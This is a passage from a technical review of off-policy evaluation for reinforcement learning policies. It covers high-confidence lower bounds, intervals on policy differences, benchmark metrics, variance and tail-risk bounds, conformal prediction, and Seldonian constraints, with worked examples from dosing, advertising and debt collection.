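The required performance, V₀, should include the cost of switching. If a new advertising system has to earn 3% more clicks to pay for itself, V₀ should be 0.0788 rather than 0.0765, and the bound of 0.077 after 2 million trajectories is too low. A hospital considering a cheaper or less burdensome treatment might accept a small loss in performance and set V₀ slightly below the baseline.

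An analyst may choose the required value V₀ after seeing the lower bound. If the bound is below the candidate's true value, the candidate meets every requirement that the bound meets, so one error probability covers all of them. The analyst can't choose δ this way. Thomas and colleagues plotted their confidence in every possible level of performance for the advertising candidate. The plot is informative, but a user who picks the confidence level at which the candidate just passes no longer has a test with a known error rate.

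If the hospital can keep collecting data, it can make δ much smaller with a relatively small increase in sample size. In Wang's formula, the minimum number of episodes grows with ln(1/δ), so lowering δ from 5% to 1% takes 54% more data, and lowering it from 5% to 0.1% takes 2.3 times as much. In the dosing example with 5% of patients on the high dose, the minimum rises from about 2,050 patients at δ = 0.05 to 3,150 at δ = 0.01.

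With a fixed log, a smaller δ means rejecting more real improvements. In the earlier example with information equivalent to 400 patients, a candidate worth 0.62 passes against a baseline of 0.58 about half the time at δ = 0.05. It would pass nearly four times in five at δ = 0.20, and only about one time in four at δ = 0.01. A δ of 0.20 may well be reasonable for a change that staff can reverse within a day, but probably not for one that could cause permanent harm.

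### When to stop collecting data

An analyst who wants to collect more data and retest after an inconclusive result needs a confidence sequence, because an ordinary bound assumes a fixed sample size. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* uses them for *gated deployment*. The analyst tracks an interval for the candidate's value minus the behaviour policy's, deploys the candidate once the whole interval is above zero, and discards it once the whole interval is below zero. The analyst keeps logging data until one of these happens. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) builds two-sided confidence sequences for policy values by allowing half of the error probability at each end.

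Gated deployment tracks one candidate policy, but the candidate may improve as data arrive. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022), Radi, Hanna and colleagues monitored a lower bound on a policy's value while the policy was still learning. In each round they collected 300 mountain car trajectories from a half-trained controller, used 20 to improve the policy and used the rest to compute a bootstrap lower bound. The policy was ready to deploy once its bound exceeded the controller's estimated value.

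Whether the monitoring worked depended on the estimator. Bounds from self-normalised importance sampling never detected an improvement in ten rounds, even when the policy was clearly better than the controller. As the policy improved, it moved away from the controller, which made the importance weights less reliable. Bounds from a learned model and from a doubly robust estimate detected the improvement by the fourth round for one of the learning algorithms.

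Radi and colleagues used fresh test data in every round and argued that this avoids the multiple comparisons problem. Fresh data keeps the error probability of each test near 5%, but the procedure stops the first time the policy passes. If the policy never became better than the controller, ten independent tests would give it up to a 40% chance of passing at least once. A user who monitors a learning policy should divide δ among the rounds, as with Daedalus.

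Collecting more data under the behaviour policy may not help if that policy never takes some of the candidate's actions. Wang proves that the analyst then has to assume that those actions earn the worst possible reward. If the candidate doesn't beat the behaviour policy on that assumption, no valid rule can accept it with probability above δ. In that case, new data help only if they come from a policy that takes the missing actions. Steier recommends checking the log's support before trying to improve the policy.

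### Releasing the policy in stages

A candidate that passes can still be worse than the baseline, so a cautious company might show it to 5% of visitors first. If it is worse, the company loses only a twentieth of what it would lose in a full release. The trial also produces much better data, because every trajectory from the candidate has a weight of 1.

In the advertising study, adding a million of the candidate's own trajectories to the 5 million from the baseline raised the lower bound only from 0.0803 to about 0.081. If clicks are roughly independent, an empirical Bernstein bound from the new million alone would have been about 0.085, close to the true value of 0.086. The pooled bound loses most of that precision because the weighted returns from the baseline are noisy. After a release, it therefore makes sense to compute a separate bound from the candidate's own data, with part of δ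 reserved for it in advance.

If the company tracks the candidate's returns with a confidence sequence, it can widen the release when the lower limit stays above the requirement and go back to the baseline when the upper limit falls below it. New trajectories also help find the next improvement. With 200 mountain car trajectories and the t or bootstrap bounds, Thomas and colleagues' single-round algorithm reached an average return of about 0.6, while the repeated version, which collected part of its data with policies it had already accepted, reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

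## Comparing the candidate with the current policy and with other candidates

The safety test compares the candidate's lower bound with a fixed number, V₀. In practice V₀ is usually an estimate of the baseline's value, often from the same log, so it has error too. The errors in the two estimates may largely cancel or add up, depending on how they are correlated. The decision therefore needs an interval on the *difference* between the two values.

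### The interval on a difference

In the usual reading that Steier describes, deployment is probably safe if the interval is narrow and its centre lies above the behaviour policy's value. This works when the comparison value is known precisely. Suppose instead that an analyst estimates the candidate's value at 0.54 and the baseline's at 0.50, each with a standard error of 0.02. The separate 95% intervals run from 0.501 to 0.579 and from 0.461 to 0.539. These overlap, so many readers would conclude that they can't distinguish the two policies using the log.

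That conclusion may be wrong. Let a and b be the errors in the two estimates, each zero on average. The variance of the difference is

E[(a − b)²] = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab],

which is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. With standard errors s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ, the covariance is ρs₁s₂, so

standard error of the difference = √( s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂ ).

If the correlation between the two estimates is 0.9, the standard error of their difference is 0.0089, and the 95% interval on the difference runs from 0.022 to 0.058. If the correlation is 0, the standard error is 0.028, and the interval runs from −0.015 to 0.095. The same two estimates, with the same separate intervals, justify a switch in the first case but not in the second.

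The standard error of the difference between two estimates is at most the sum of their standard errors. Under the normal approximation, if intervals computed separately for two policies don't overlap, that therefore indicates a real difference, but if they overlap, the difference may or may not be real.

Treating the baseline's value as known can also lead to the wrong decision. The candidate's 95% lower bound is 0.507, above the baseline's estimate of 0.50. But if the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated, the lower bound on the difference is −0.007 and the candidate should fail. When the two standard errors are equal, ignoring the baseline's error is too optimistic if the correlation is below 0.5 and too cautious if it is above 0.5.

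### Where the correlation comes from

Two estimates from one log are correlated because the same patients enter both. With importance weights w₁ for the candidate and w₂ for the baseline, the estimated difference is the average over the log of

(w₁ − w₂) G,

where G is the return. An analyst who computes this number for each trajectory can use its standard deviation directly, without working out the covariance. If both policies would treat a patient alike, the two weights are equal and the patient adds nothing to the sum.

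Suppose doctors chose between a high and a low dose at random, with equal probability, for 2,000 patients. The true recovery rate is 0.54 under the candidate policy and 0.50 under the baseline. The standard error of each policy's estimated recovery rate is about 0.02, however often the two policies choose the same dose. But the width of the interval on the difference depends heavily on how often they agree, as these calculations for an estimated difference of 0.04 show.

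| Share of patients for whom both policies choose the same dose | Correlation of the estimates | 95% interval on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.35 | −0.023 to 0.103 |
| 50% | 0.33 | −0.005 to 0.085 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.012 to 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.020 to 0.060 |

The correlation in the first row is negative because each patient counts towards only one of the two policies' estimates. If by chance 1,050 patients receive the high dose instead of 1,000, the estimate for the high-dose policy tends to rise and the estimate for the low-dose policy tends to fall. One of each patient's two weights is always 0, so the product of the weighted returns is 0 and the covariance per patient is 0 − 0.54 × 0.50 = −0.27. Self-normalised estimates don't depend on how many patients happened to receive each dose. Their correlation here is about 0, and the interval narrows to between −0.004 and 0.084.

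The algorithm in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, which looks for close rivals to the leading policy, makes use of this effect. Sawarni and colleagues keep a rival on the list if its estimated value falls short of the leader's by no more than a constant times

α² + α√D,

where α shrinks roughly as 1/√n and D is the average absolute difference between the two policies' weighted returns, after rescaling. A rival that treats nearly everyone as the leader does has a small D, so a much smaller gap is enough to rule it out.

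An estimate from a learned value function does not provide a single term for each trajectory, but the episode bootstrap can still preserve the correlation between the two policies' estimates. The analyst evaluates both policies on each resampled log and records the difference. Separate resamples for the two policies would lose the correlation and usually widen the interval.

*Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process (2022)* proves that its estimates for several policies jointly follow a normal distribution in large samples, and derives an interval for the difference between any two. The proof requires the policies not to be too similar, because the difference between the estimates for two identical policies has no variance and the normal approximation fails.

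### When the baseline produced the log

If the baseline is also the behaviour policy, its weight is 1 for every trajectory, and each term becomes

(w − 1) G.

In the earlier dosing example, 50 of 1,000 patients received the high dose, with a weight of 20, and 35 of them recovered. Suppose 545 of the other 950 recovered, so the baseline's recovery rate is 0.58. Each recovery on the high dose contributes 19 and every other recovery contributes −1, so the estimated gain is (35 × 19 − 545) / 1,000 = 0.12. Its standard error is 0.115, barely below the 0.116 for the candidate's value alone. The correlation between the candidate's and baseline's estimates is only 0.16, because the candidate's is based on 50 patients and the baseline's on all 1,000.

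Another candidate would give the high dose to 10% of patients instead of 5%. Its estimated value is 0.586, with a standard error of 0.017, and the correlation with the baseline's estimate is 0.93. The gain is 0.0063, with a standard error of 0.0060. Both figures are one nineteenth of those for the candidate that gives everyone the high dose, so the evidence of an improvement is exactly as strong. For a single decision, a small change towards a new policy is therefore as easy to verify as the full change, provided that the analyst estimates the difference between the candidate and the baseline. Comparing 0.586 with a fixed 0.58 would give a gain of 0.006 with a much larger standard error of 0.017.

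The guaranteed bounds require non-negative terms, but (w − 1)G can be negative. If returns lie between 0 and 1, (w − 1)G is never below −1, so the analyst can add 1 to every term, compute a truncated or betting bound, and subtract 1 from the result.

Trajectories missing from the log do little harm here, as with the lower bound on a single value, because they only make the candidate look worse.

That protection disappears when a policy other than the baseline produced the log, because the log may then lack trajectories that the baseline would produce. Suppose a hospital uses 10,000 records from another clinic, and 5% of the patients have kidney disease. The hospital's baseline gives these patients the high dose, the candidate gives them the low dose, and the clinic's doctors gave them the high dose only once in 1,000 cases. The three policies are otherwise identical, and every patient has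 a 52% chance of recovery on either dose, so the true difference in recovery rate between the candidate and the baseline is zero.

In 61% of such logs, no kidney patient received the high dose. The baseline's weighted estimate then counts all kidney patients as failures, and the candidate appears better by about 0.026, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.029. The two estimates have an apparent correlation of 0.95, but their true correlation over repeated logs is only 0.09, because the baseline's estimate occasionally includes a patient with a weight of 1,000. The true standard error of the difference is 0.051, more than 30 times the estimated one.

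The covariance is estimated from the same heavy-tailed data as the variances, so a high correlation in the log doesn't prove that the errors cancel. A hospital with good records of its own patients should estimate the baseline's value from those records and treat the error in that estimate as independent of the error in the candidate's.

### The gain from the best available policy

A team may want to know whether any policy in a given class would improve on the baseline enough to justify developing it. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, estimate the value of the best policy in a class minus the value of a baseline. If the upper limit of the confidence interval for this difference is below the cost of developing a policy, the project isn't worth starting.

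Their data come from adaptive experiments, which change the treatment probabilities as results arrive, usually to give more people the treatment that looks best. For each new participant, the method learns the best policy from earlier participants only. It then computes

(m − q) × Y / p,

where m is 1 if the learned policy would choose the treatment the participant actually received and 0 otherwise, q is the baseline's probability of that treatment, p is the experiment's probability of it, and Y is the outcome. The final estimate averages these paired terms, giving less weight to the noisier ones. To save computation, the analyst can update the policy after batches of participants.

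In the analysis by Whitehouse and colleagues, subtracting the baseline also keeps the variance of the terms steady as the learned policy changes. Their proof therefore works even if the probability of assigning an unpromising treatment falls almost as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of participants so far. The proof also works when several policies are tied for best.

In a simulated problem with infinitely many equally good policies, learning and evaluating a policy on the same data gave 95% intervals with coverage of only about 51% to 66%. The sequential method's coverage was close to 95% when the experiment kept exploring fairly actively, but fell to between 77% and 82% when treatment probabilities shrank as 1/√t. In that setting, one method that split the data in half had better coverage, but its intervals were about 1.5 times as wide. In a second test based on joke ratings, learning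 and evaluating on the same data gave coverage of only 2% to 10%.

Whitehouse and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in Jordan that offered job seekers cash, information or help with planning their search. They compared the best policy with giving everyone the control treatment, which was a small payment and a leaflet. The estimated gain in employment from the best policy was 0.26 percentage points after six weeks (interval −1.98 to 2.51), 2.09 after two months (−1.53 to 5.71) and −0.07 after four months (−2.65 to 2.50). A Bayesian method, which assumes a single best treatment for each type of person, gave estimates of 1.70, 4.42 and 2.73, with all three intervals above zero.

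The sequential method found a gain of 7.12 points (1.25 to 12.99) for Syrian refugees after two months, but this is the only one of six combinations of nationality and follow-up time whose interval excludes zero. Its p-value is about 0.02, and a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons would raise that to about 0.10. The result is a good reason to run another trial, but it is weak evidence for changing the policy permanently.

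### Ranking many candidates

An analyst with dozens of candidates may first want to know which are most promising. Researchers commonly judge methods for choosing among them by two measures. *Rank correlation* compares the order of the policies by estimated value with their order by true value. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if they are reversed. *Regret* is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the chosen one.

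Neither rank correlation nor regret shows whether the chosen policy is good enough to deploy. Suppose four candidates have true values of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and a method estimates them at 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The rank correlation is 1 and the regret is 0, but every estimate is 0.30 too high, and the chosen policy's true value of 0.55 is below a baseline of 0.58. The shared error cancels when the analyst compares candidates with one another, but not when the analyst compares them with a baseline whose value comes from its own average return.

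A high rank correlation is also compatible with a disastrous first choice. If a method puts n policies in the correct order except that it moves the worst one to the top, the rank correlation is

1 − 6/(n + 1).

With 96 policies, this is 0.94, even though the method recommends the worst policy of all.

### What the older benchmarks found

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) introduced DOPE, a standard set of simulated control tasks for comparing methods that estimate a policy's value from logged data. Each task has a fixed log and between 10 and 96 policies. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues ran every policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true value, then tested six kinds of estimator, including fitted Q-evaluation, learned models and importance sampling.

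No method came close to perfect on any measure. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first group of tasks, where the logs covered a wide range of behaviour and the candidates had learned from those logs. It was only 0.25 in the second group, where the logs were often narrower and most candidates had learned from other data. In the second group, one version of fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest error and regret, but importance sampling and a doubly robust method ranked the policies better.

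Fu and colleagues also found two kinds of failure. On some tasks, a learned model gave all the policies similar values, which makes the choice between them nearly arbitrary. On others, fitted Q-evaluation greatly overestimated poor policies, which is more dangerous because it can rank a bad policy first.

Other early results also depended on how far the candidates were from the logged data. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning (2020)*, the rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for algorithms that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, but quite low on the hardest movement tasks for D4PG, which has no such restriction. In *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking (2021)*, each of the standard evaluation methods had a negative rank correlation on at least one task, so following its ranking there would have been worse than ignoring it.

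These figures may still overstate how well the methods work. Many of the DOPE policies are snapshots of one agent at different stages of training, from nearly random to expert. Telling a nearly random policy from an expert one is much easier than ranking five well-trained candidates whose values differ by 0.01. The benchmarks also provided little evidence about intervals. Koul (2022), in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, observed that hardly any work tested the quality of confidence estimates for such comparisons, and created a benchmark to test them.

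### The risk of testing a shortlist

Companies often use logged data only to draw up a shortlist of k policies, which they then try on real users. Regret on such a list depends only on its best policy, but the users also bear the cost of the others. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore proposed a measure modelled on the Sharpe ratio in finance:

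SharpeRatio@k is the true value of the best policy on the shortlist minus the value of the behaviour policy, all divided by the standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist.

In one illustration, one method underestimates some very good policies and another overestimates some poor ones. Both have a mean squared error of 11.3, a rank correlation of 0.413 and a regret of 0. But the second method puts worse policies among its top three, so it has a lower SharpeRatio@3.

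Kiyohara and colleagues then compared several evaluation methods in 70 trials on seven control tasks. The best method according to SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best according to rank correlation in 36 trials, mean squared error in 42 and regret in 59. In mountain car, a method that ranked highly on both mean squared error and regret produced some of the worst shortlists when k was above 3.

The new measure also has a flaw, because the standard deviation penalises unusually good policies as much as bad ones. Suppose the behaviour policy is worth 0.58. A shortlist with values of 0.59 and 0.60 has a ratio of 0.02/0.005 = 4, while one with values of 0.60 and 0.70 has a ratio of 0.12/0.05 = 2.4. The second list scores lower even though its worst policy is as good as the best policy on the first. For a deployment decision, it is more useful to report the gain from the best policy alongside either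 the value of the worst one or the average loss during the trial.

### Newer benchmarks

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation (2026)* compares a learned reward model with importance weighting. Which method had lower regret, averaged over the datasets, depended on whether the list had three candidates or seven. For the datasets from randomised trials, the paper identifies the "best" policy from a noisy estimate, so some apparent mistakes may be correct choices. The paper also uses the name SharpeRatio@k for a different quantity, a policy's estimated value divided by the standard deviation of that estimate, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

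In *JUBILEE*, Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026) simulated debt collection with a million loans per run. They compared four policies: the current one, a text message with a small discount, a visit to the borrower with a larger discount, and a mixture that sends texts early and visits later. To measure the true differences precisely, they gave every policy the same simulated borrowers and the same random draws. The standard error was at most 1.88 dollars per decision for a policy's value and at most 0.61 dollars for a difference between two policies. If the borrowers had been independent across policies, the standard error of a difference could have been as high as 2.7 dollars.

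In half of the 80 runs, hidden facts about borrowers influenced how the current policy treated them. In those runs, most of the methods based on the full log underestimated the visiting policy's value by about a fifth. Several of them agreed to within about two dollars on average, but all of these were more than 50 dollars too low. These methods are almost the same formula on such coarse data, so their agreement was not evidence of accuracy.

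Whether the error mattered depended on how Prado and colleagues defined value. Their first measure was the balance recovered, reduced by the discount offered at the first decision. The visiting policy really was the worst of the four by that measure, so underestimating it could not lead anyone to reject the best policy. Their second measure was the cash received, before subtracting the cost of contacting borrowers. The visiting policy was the best by that measure, and the methods based on the full log failed to select it in nearly every run with hidden influences.

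Estimates based only on decisions that the simulator randomised by design didn't have this large error. However, in each run, fewer than 1,500 of those decisions matched any one fixed policy, such as always visiting. The intervals were about three times as wide, which often left the choice of policy uncertain.

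## Bounding variance, bad outcomes and single cases

A confidence interval on a policy's value estimates its average outcome, and a policy with a better average can still cause more disasters. Suppose a hospital scores each patient's outcome from 0 (a disaster such as death) to 1 (a full recovery). Under the baseline policy, 2% of patients score 0 and the rest score 0.70. Under the candidate policy, 6% score 0 and the rest score 0.80. The intervals below are typical of what we would get from 10,000 patients treated under each policy.

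| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.686 | 0.752 |
| 95% interval for the value | 0.684 to 0.688 | 0.748 to 0.756 |
| Standard deviation of returns | 0.098 | 0.190 |
| Average of the worst 10% of returns | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Disasters per 10,000 patients | 200 | 600 |

The candidate easily passes the safety test, yet it triples the number of disasters. More data would not change the test result, because the estimated value is already accurate.

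### Three meanings of uncertainty

People use the word "uncertainty" for three different quantities, and only one of them shrinks to zero as the log grows.

The *variance of returns* measures how much outcomes differ from patient to patient. It is a property of the policy and its environment, so collecting more data does not change it. The candidate's returns have a standard deviation of 0.19, and data from a million patients would only make the analyst's estimate of that figure more precise.

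The *variance of the estimate* measures how much the estimated value would change if the hospital had drawn a different log. A confidence interval on the value reflects this variance. The candidate's standard error is 0.019 with 100 patients and 0.0019 with 10,000.

The *spread of predictions for one case* is the range in which the next patient's return is likely to fall. For the candidate, a 95% range must run from 0 to 0.80 however large the log is, because 6% of patients score 0. More data can correct a badly fitted prediction, but after that the range will narrow only if the hospital learns something new about each patient, such as a test result that shows who is at risk.

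Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, warn against confusing the variance of returns with the variance of the estimate, which is easy to do with importance weights. In the earlier dosing example, doctors gave the high dose with probability 0.05 and the candidate would give it to everyone. If 70% of patients recover on that dose, the variance of the candidate's returns is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. But the weighted returns are 20 for 3.5% of the logged patients and 0 for the rest, so their variance is about 13.5. Dividing 13.5 by the number of patients gives the variance of the estimate, but 13.5 doesn't measure how much patients' outcomes would vary.

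### Bounding the variance of returns

Chandak, Shankar and Thomas start from the identity that a variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Importance sampling can estimate both averages. Their estimate is

(average of wG² over the log) − (average of wG over one half) × (average of wG over the other half).

Using two halves of the data avoids the bias that comes from squaring a single average. The square of an unbiased average is too high in expectation, by the variance of that average. In the dosing example with 1,000 patients, squaring a single average would make the estimated variance of returns too low by 0.0135, or about 6%. With long trajectories, the bias can be larger than the variance being estimated. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product of their averages does not have this bias. However, the variance estimate can be negative,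 and replacing negative values with 0 makes it biased again.

When returns are never negative, an upper bound on the average squared return minus the square of a lower bound on the average return gives an upper bound on the variance. The analyst splits δ between the two bounds. When the variance is much smaller than the two terms being subtracted, small relative errors in the bounds can produce a large relative error in the result. For the candidate in the table, the average squared return is 0.602 and the average return is 0.752. If the bounds are 0.62 and 0.74, each within about 3% of the true value, the upper bound on the variance is 0.072, twice the true variance of 0.036.

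Truncating large positive weighted returns is valid only for lower bounds, because it lowers their mean. For an upper bound, Chandak and colleagues subtract the largest possible return from every return before weighting, so that no term is positive, and add it back at the end. Truncating the large negative terms can then only raise the mean, so the upper bound stays valid. They tested the bounds on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a gridworld. As with bounds on the mean, the bootstrap gave tighter bounds than the guaranteed methods.

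### Reweighting the whole distribution

A high variance can come from unusually good outcomes as well as from bad ones, so a hospital worried about disasters needs bounds on the lower tail. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the entire distribution of returns and derive everything else from it. For any level x, whether a patient's return is at or below x is an outcome with only two values, and importance sampling can estimate how often it would happen under the candidate:

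F̂(x) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ × [1 if Gᵢ ≤ x, otherwise 0].

Suppose a log covers 10,000 patients, and doctors chose the candidate's treatment at random for one in ten. About 1,000 patients then have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 0. If 60 of those 1,000 had a disaster, F̂(0) = 60 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.06. Repeating this for every x gives the full curve. The median is the return at which the curve reaches 0.5, and other quantiles are found the same way. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 10%, shown in the fourth row of the table, is the average of the worst 10% of returns.

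Chandak and colleagues choose several levels of return and compute a lower and an upper limit for the curve at each, dividing δ among them. The curve never falls as x rises, so these limits also restrict it between the chosen levels. Together they form a band that contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1 − δ. The lower bound on any quantity is the lowest value that any curve inside the band would give. These bounds all hold whenever the band contains the true curve, so the analyst can check the mean, the median and the CVaR without a further correction.

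Suppose the band shows that at most 8% of the candidate's patients would score 0.79 or less. The worst curve inside the band puts those 8% at 0 and everyone else at 0.79, so the mean is at least 0.92 × 0.79 = 0.727, close to the true 0.752. On that curve, the worst 10% of patients are the 8% at 0 and another 2% at 0.79, so the lower bound on the CVaR is 0.158, compared with a true value of 0.32. Two percentage points of doubt about the disaster rate therefore have little effect on the bound on the mean but roughly halve the bound on the CVaR.

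In experiments by Chandak and colleagues, bounds on the variance and the CVaR also needed more trajectories to become narrow than bounds on the median did. The band was competitive with the truncated bound designed for the mean, and it often needed a tenth of the data that the specialised variance bounds needed. It still has the usual limits of importance sampling.

Any estimator needs more data when the outcome is rare, because a small log may not contain a single case. If a treatment causes a disaster in one patient in 1,000 and only 300 logged patients received it, there is a 74% chance that the log contains no disasters. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 patients on the treatment without a single disaster. If doctors gave the treatment to 5% of patients, the log would have to cover about 60,000 patients.

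### Prediction intervals for the next patient

A doctor treating one patient wants to know how that patient is likely to fare. *Conformal prediction* gives an interval for a single outcome. The analyst fits a model that predicts returns, then records how far off its prediction is for each patient in a separate *calibration set*. With 99 calibration patients, the 90% interval for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest of those errors.

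This works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to have any rank, from smallest error to largest, among the 100. So the chance of a rank of 90 or lower is at least 90%. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any model, although a poor model's larger errors make the intervals wider.

Logged patients and future patients under a new policy come from different populations, because the doctors treated the logged patients differently than the new policy would. The analyst again corrects for this by reweighting, here by giving each calibration patient a weight when ranking the errors. If doctors gave the high dose to a random 5% of patients and the candidate policy gives it to everyone, only calibration patients who received the high dose show how large the errors will be. If doctors gave that dose less often to older patients, each older patient who received it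 has to count for more.

In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022), Taufiq, Ton and colleagues developed this approach for single decisions and proved finite-sample guarantees. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022), a separate paper from the same month, states two assumptions for the single-decision case. No unrecorded factor may influence both the treatment and the outcome, and the behaviour policy must give each treatment at least some fixed positive probability for every patient.

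### Conformal intervals for endless sequences

Over many decisions, weights for whole trajectories become as unstable here as they are for lower bounds. A treatment with no fixed end raises another difficulty, because no log contains a complete return from which to measure an error. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, published in October 2025, address both problems:

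1. Fit a model of the candidate's full distribution of returns from each state, using part of the log.
2. For each state in the calibration set, add up the next k discounted rewards in the log. Then draw a random return from the model for the state reached after those k steps, discount it, and add it to the sum. The total is a *pseudo-return*.
3. Measure how far each pseudo-return is from the model's average prediction.
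4. Draw calibration segments at random, favouring those with high importance weights, and form an interval from the ranked errors. Repeat this many times and combine the intervals.

Each weight covers k actions and a correction for how common the starting state is, so it doesn't multiply over the whole sequence. In large samples, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ × (average error in the weights) − √( 2Lγᵏ W ),

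where 1 − α is the stated level, L is a limit on how concentrated the returns are, and W measures the largest error in the modelled distributions. With γ = 0.8, going from k = 1 to k = 5 reduces the last term by 36%. But a longer segment makes the weights harder to estimate, so the other error term can grow.

Gan and colleagues tested 90% intervals on a two-state problem where the candidate policy's probabilities of moving between states differed slightly from the behaviour policy's. The results below are averages over 100 runs.

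| Logged steps used (k) | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 3 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 93% | 8.90 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.26 |

Much of that width is unavoidable, because chance variation in the rewards would make even a perfect 90% interval at least 5.5 wide. Intervals taken directly from the learned distribution, without the conformal step, had coverage below 90%. In mountain car, the conformal intervals also came close to 90% coverage.

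These results are encouraging, but they come from an easy version of the problem. In the two-state test, no single action had an importance weight above 1.5, compared with 20 in the dosing example. In mountain car, the behaviour policy followed a trained controller 30% of the time and otherwise moved at random, while the candidate followed it 20% of the time. The method also has a setting for combining the intervals, which Gan and colleagues chose using simulated returns that a real log would not provide. With k between 2 and 4, though, a poor choice widened the intervals but coverage stayed at 90% or above.

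### Coverage on average is not coverage for each patient

A 90% conformal interval contains the true return for 90% of patients across the whole population. Suppose a tenth of patients have kidney disease. If the intervals contain the true return for 95% of other patients but only 45% of kidney patients, the overall figure is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. The guarantee holds, but a doctor who quotes these intervals to kidney patients will be wrong 55% of the time.

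*Marginal coverage* is coverage averaged over cases, and *conditional coverage* is coverage given a particular case. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) analyses the two separately. The difference matters for Gan and colleagues' intervals, which have the same width in every state. If returns vary more from some states than from others, the intervals are too narrow in the states where outcomes are least predictable.

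An analyst can calibrate separately for a group such as kidney patients, but the sample soon becomes too small. If about 100 of 1,000 calibration patients have kidney disease and doctors gave 5% of them the high dose, only five patients are left, and a 90% conformal interval needs at least nine. For a patient with a unique history, there are no matching cases to rank, so the analyst has to assume that similar patients have similar errors.

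The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration patients, the intervals' true coverage is typically about three percentage points above or below 90%.

### Letting the user define unacceptable behaviour

The hospital in the opening example could try to prevent disasters by scoring them −2 instead of 0. The baseline would then score 0.646, above the candidate's 0.632. But someone has to choose the penalty, and a learning algorithm may still pick a harmful policy because its estimate of the new score is wrong.

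Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed that users state such limits directly. They named their algorithms *Seldonian* after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies one or more measures of bad behaviour gᵢ, each with its own tolerated error probability δᵢ, and the algorithm must satisfy

Pr( gᵢ(returned policy) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i.

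A positive gᵢ means unacceptable behaviour. For example, g could be the candidate's disaster rate minus the baseline's. In the opening example that is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, so the candidate should fail no matter how good its average is. The user has to recognise a disaster in the records, but doesn't need to know how often any policy causes one.

The algorithm applies the held-out safety test to each constraint and returns the candidate policy only if it passes every test. A hospital might allow a 5% risk that the new policy lowers the average outcome and a 1% risk that it leads to more disasters. Each risk limit then holds separately, and the chance of violating at least one constraint is at most 6%. According to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, the group's previous algorithms allowed only one constraint, a minimum expected return.

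Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The policy chose how much insulin to inject before a meal, and each trajectory was one day. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death, so they required that a new policy not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. They compared the Seldonian algorithm with one that simply returned the policy with the highest importance-sampling estimate.

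The ordinary algorithm often returned policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. It found improvements with one to five months of data. The supplement describes the reinforcement learning algorithm as *quasi-Seldonian*, meaning it relies on approximations such as treating averages as normally distributed.

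The experiment was a proof of principle in a simulator. Its constraint applied to the *average* level of harm, so a policy can satisfy it while making low blood sugar more common for some patients and less common for others. The method also cannot prevent kinds of harm that the user did not specify.

### Certifying the training data

A Seldonian algorithm needs a measure of harm for every trajectory. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, consider cases in which nobody can write down a reliable measure, but people can say which of two short clips looks safer and can occasionally judge whether a whole episode exceeded its safety budget. Their method has four steps:

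1. Train a model to give each state a safety score, so that the safer clip in each pair tends to have the higher total.
2. Score every trajectory in the log by the average score of its states.
3. Use 200 yes-or-no judgements on randomly drawn trajectories to choose a threshold, and keep only the trajectories above it.
4. Train a policy to imitate the trajectories that remain.

The guarantee concerns step 3. With a tolerated unsafe share α and an error probability δ,

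Pr( the method issues a certificate and more than α of the selected trajectories are unsafe ) ≤ δ.

Haroon and Fleming mainly used α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. Their method first tests the safest-looking 15% of the log, which contains about 30 of the 200 judged trajectories. If just over 25% of that selection were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe trajectories among the 30 would be slightly under 10%, so a selection with at most four passes. The method then tests lower and lower thresholds until one fails, and keeps the last that passed. If the first test fails, it issues no certificate. The repeated tests need no Bonferroni correction, because a false certificate is possible only if the first selection that is truly too unsafe passes, and that selection is tested only once.

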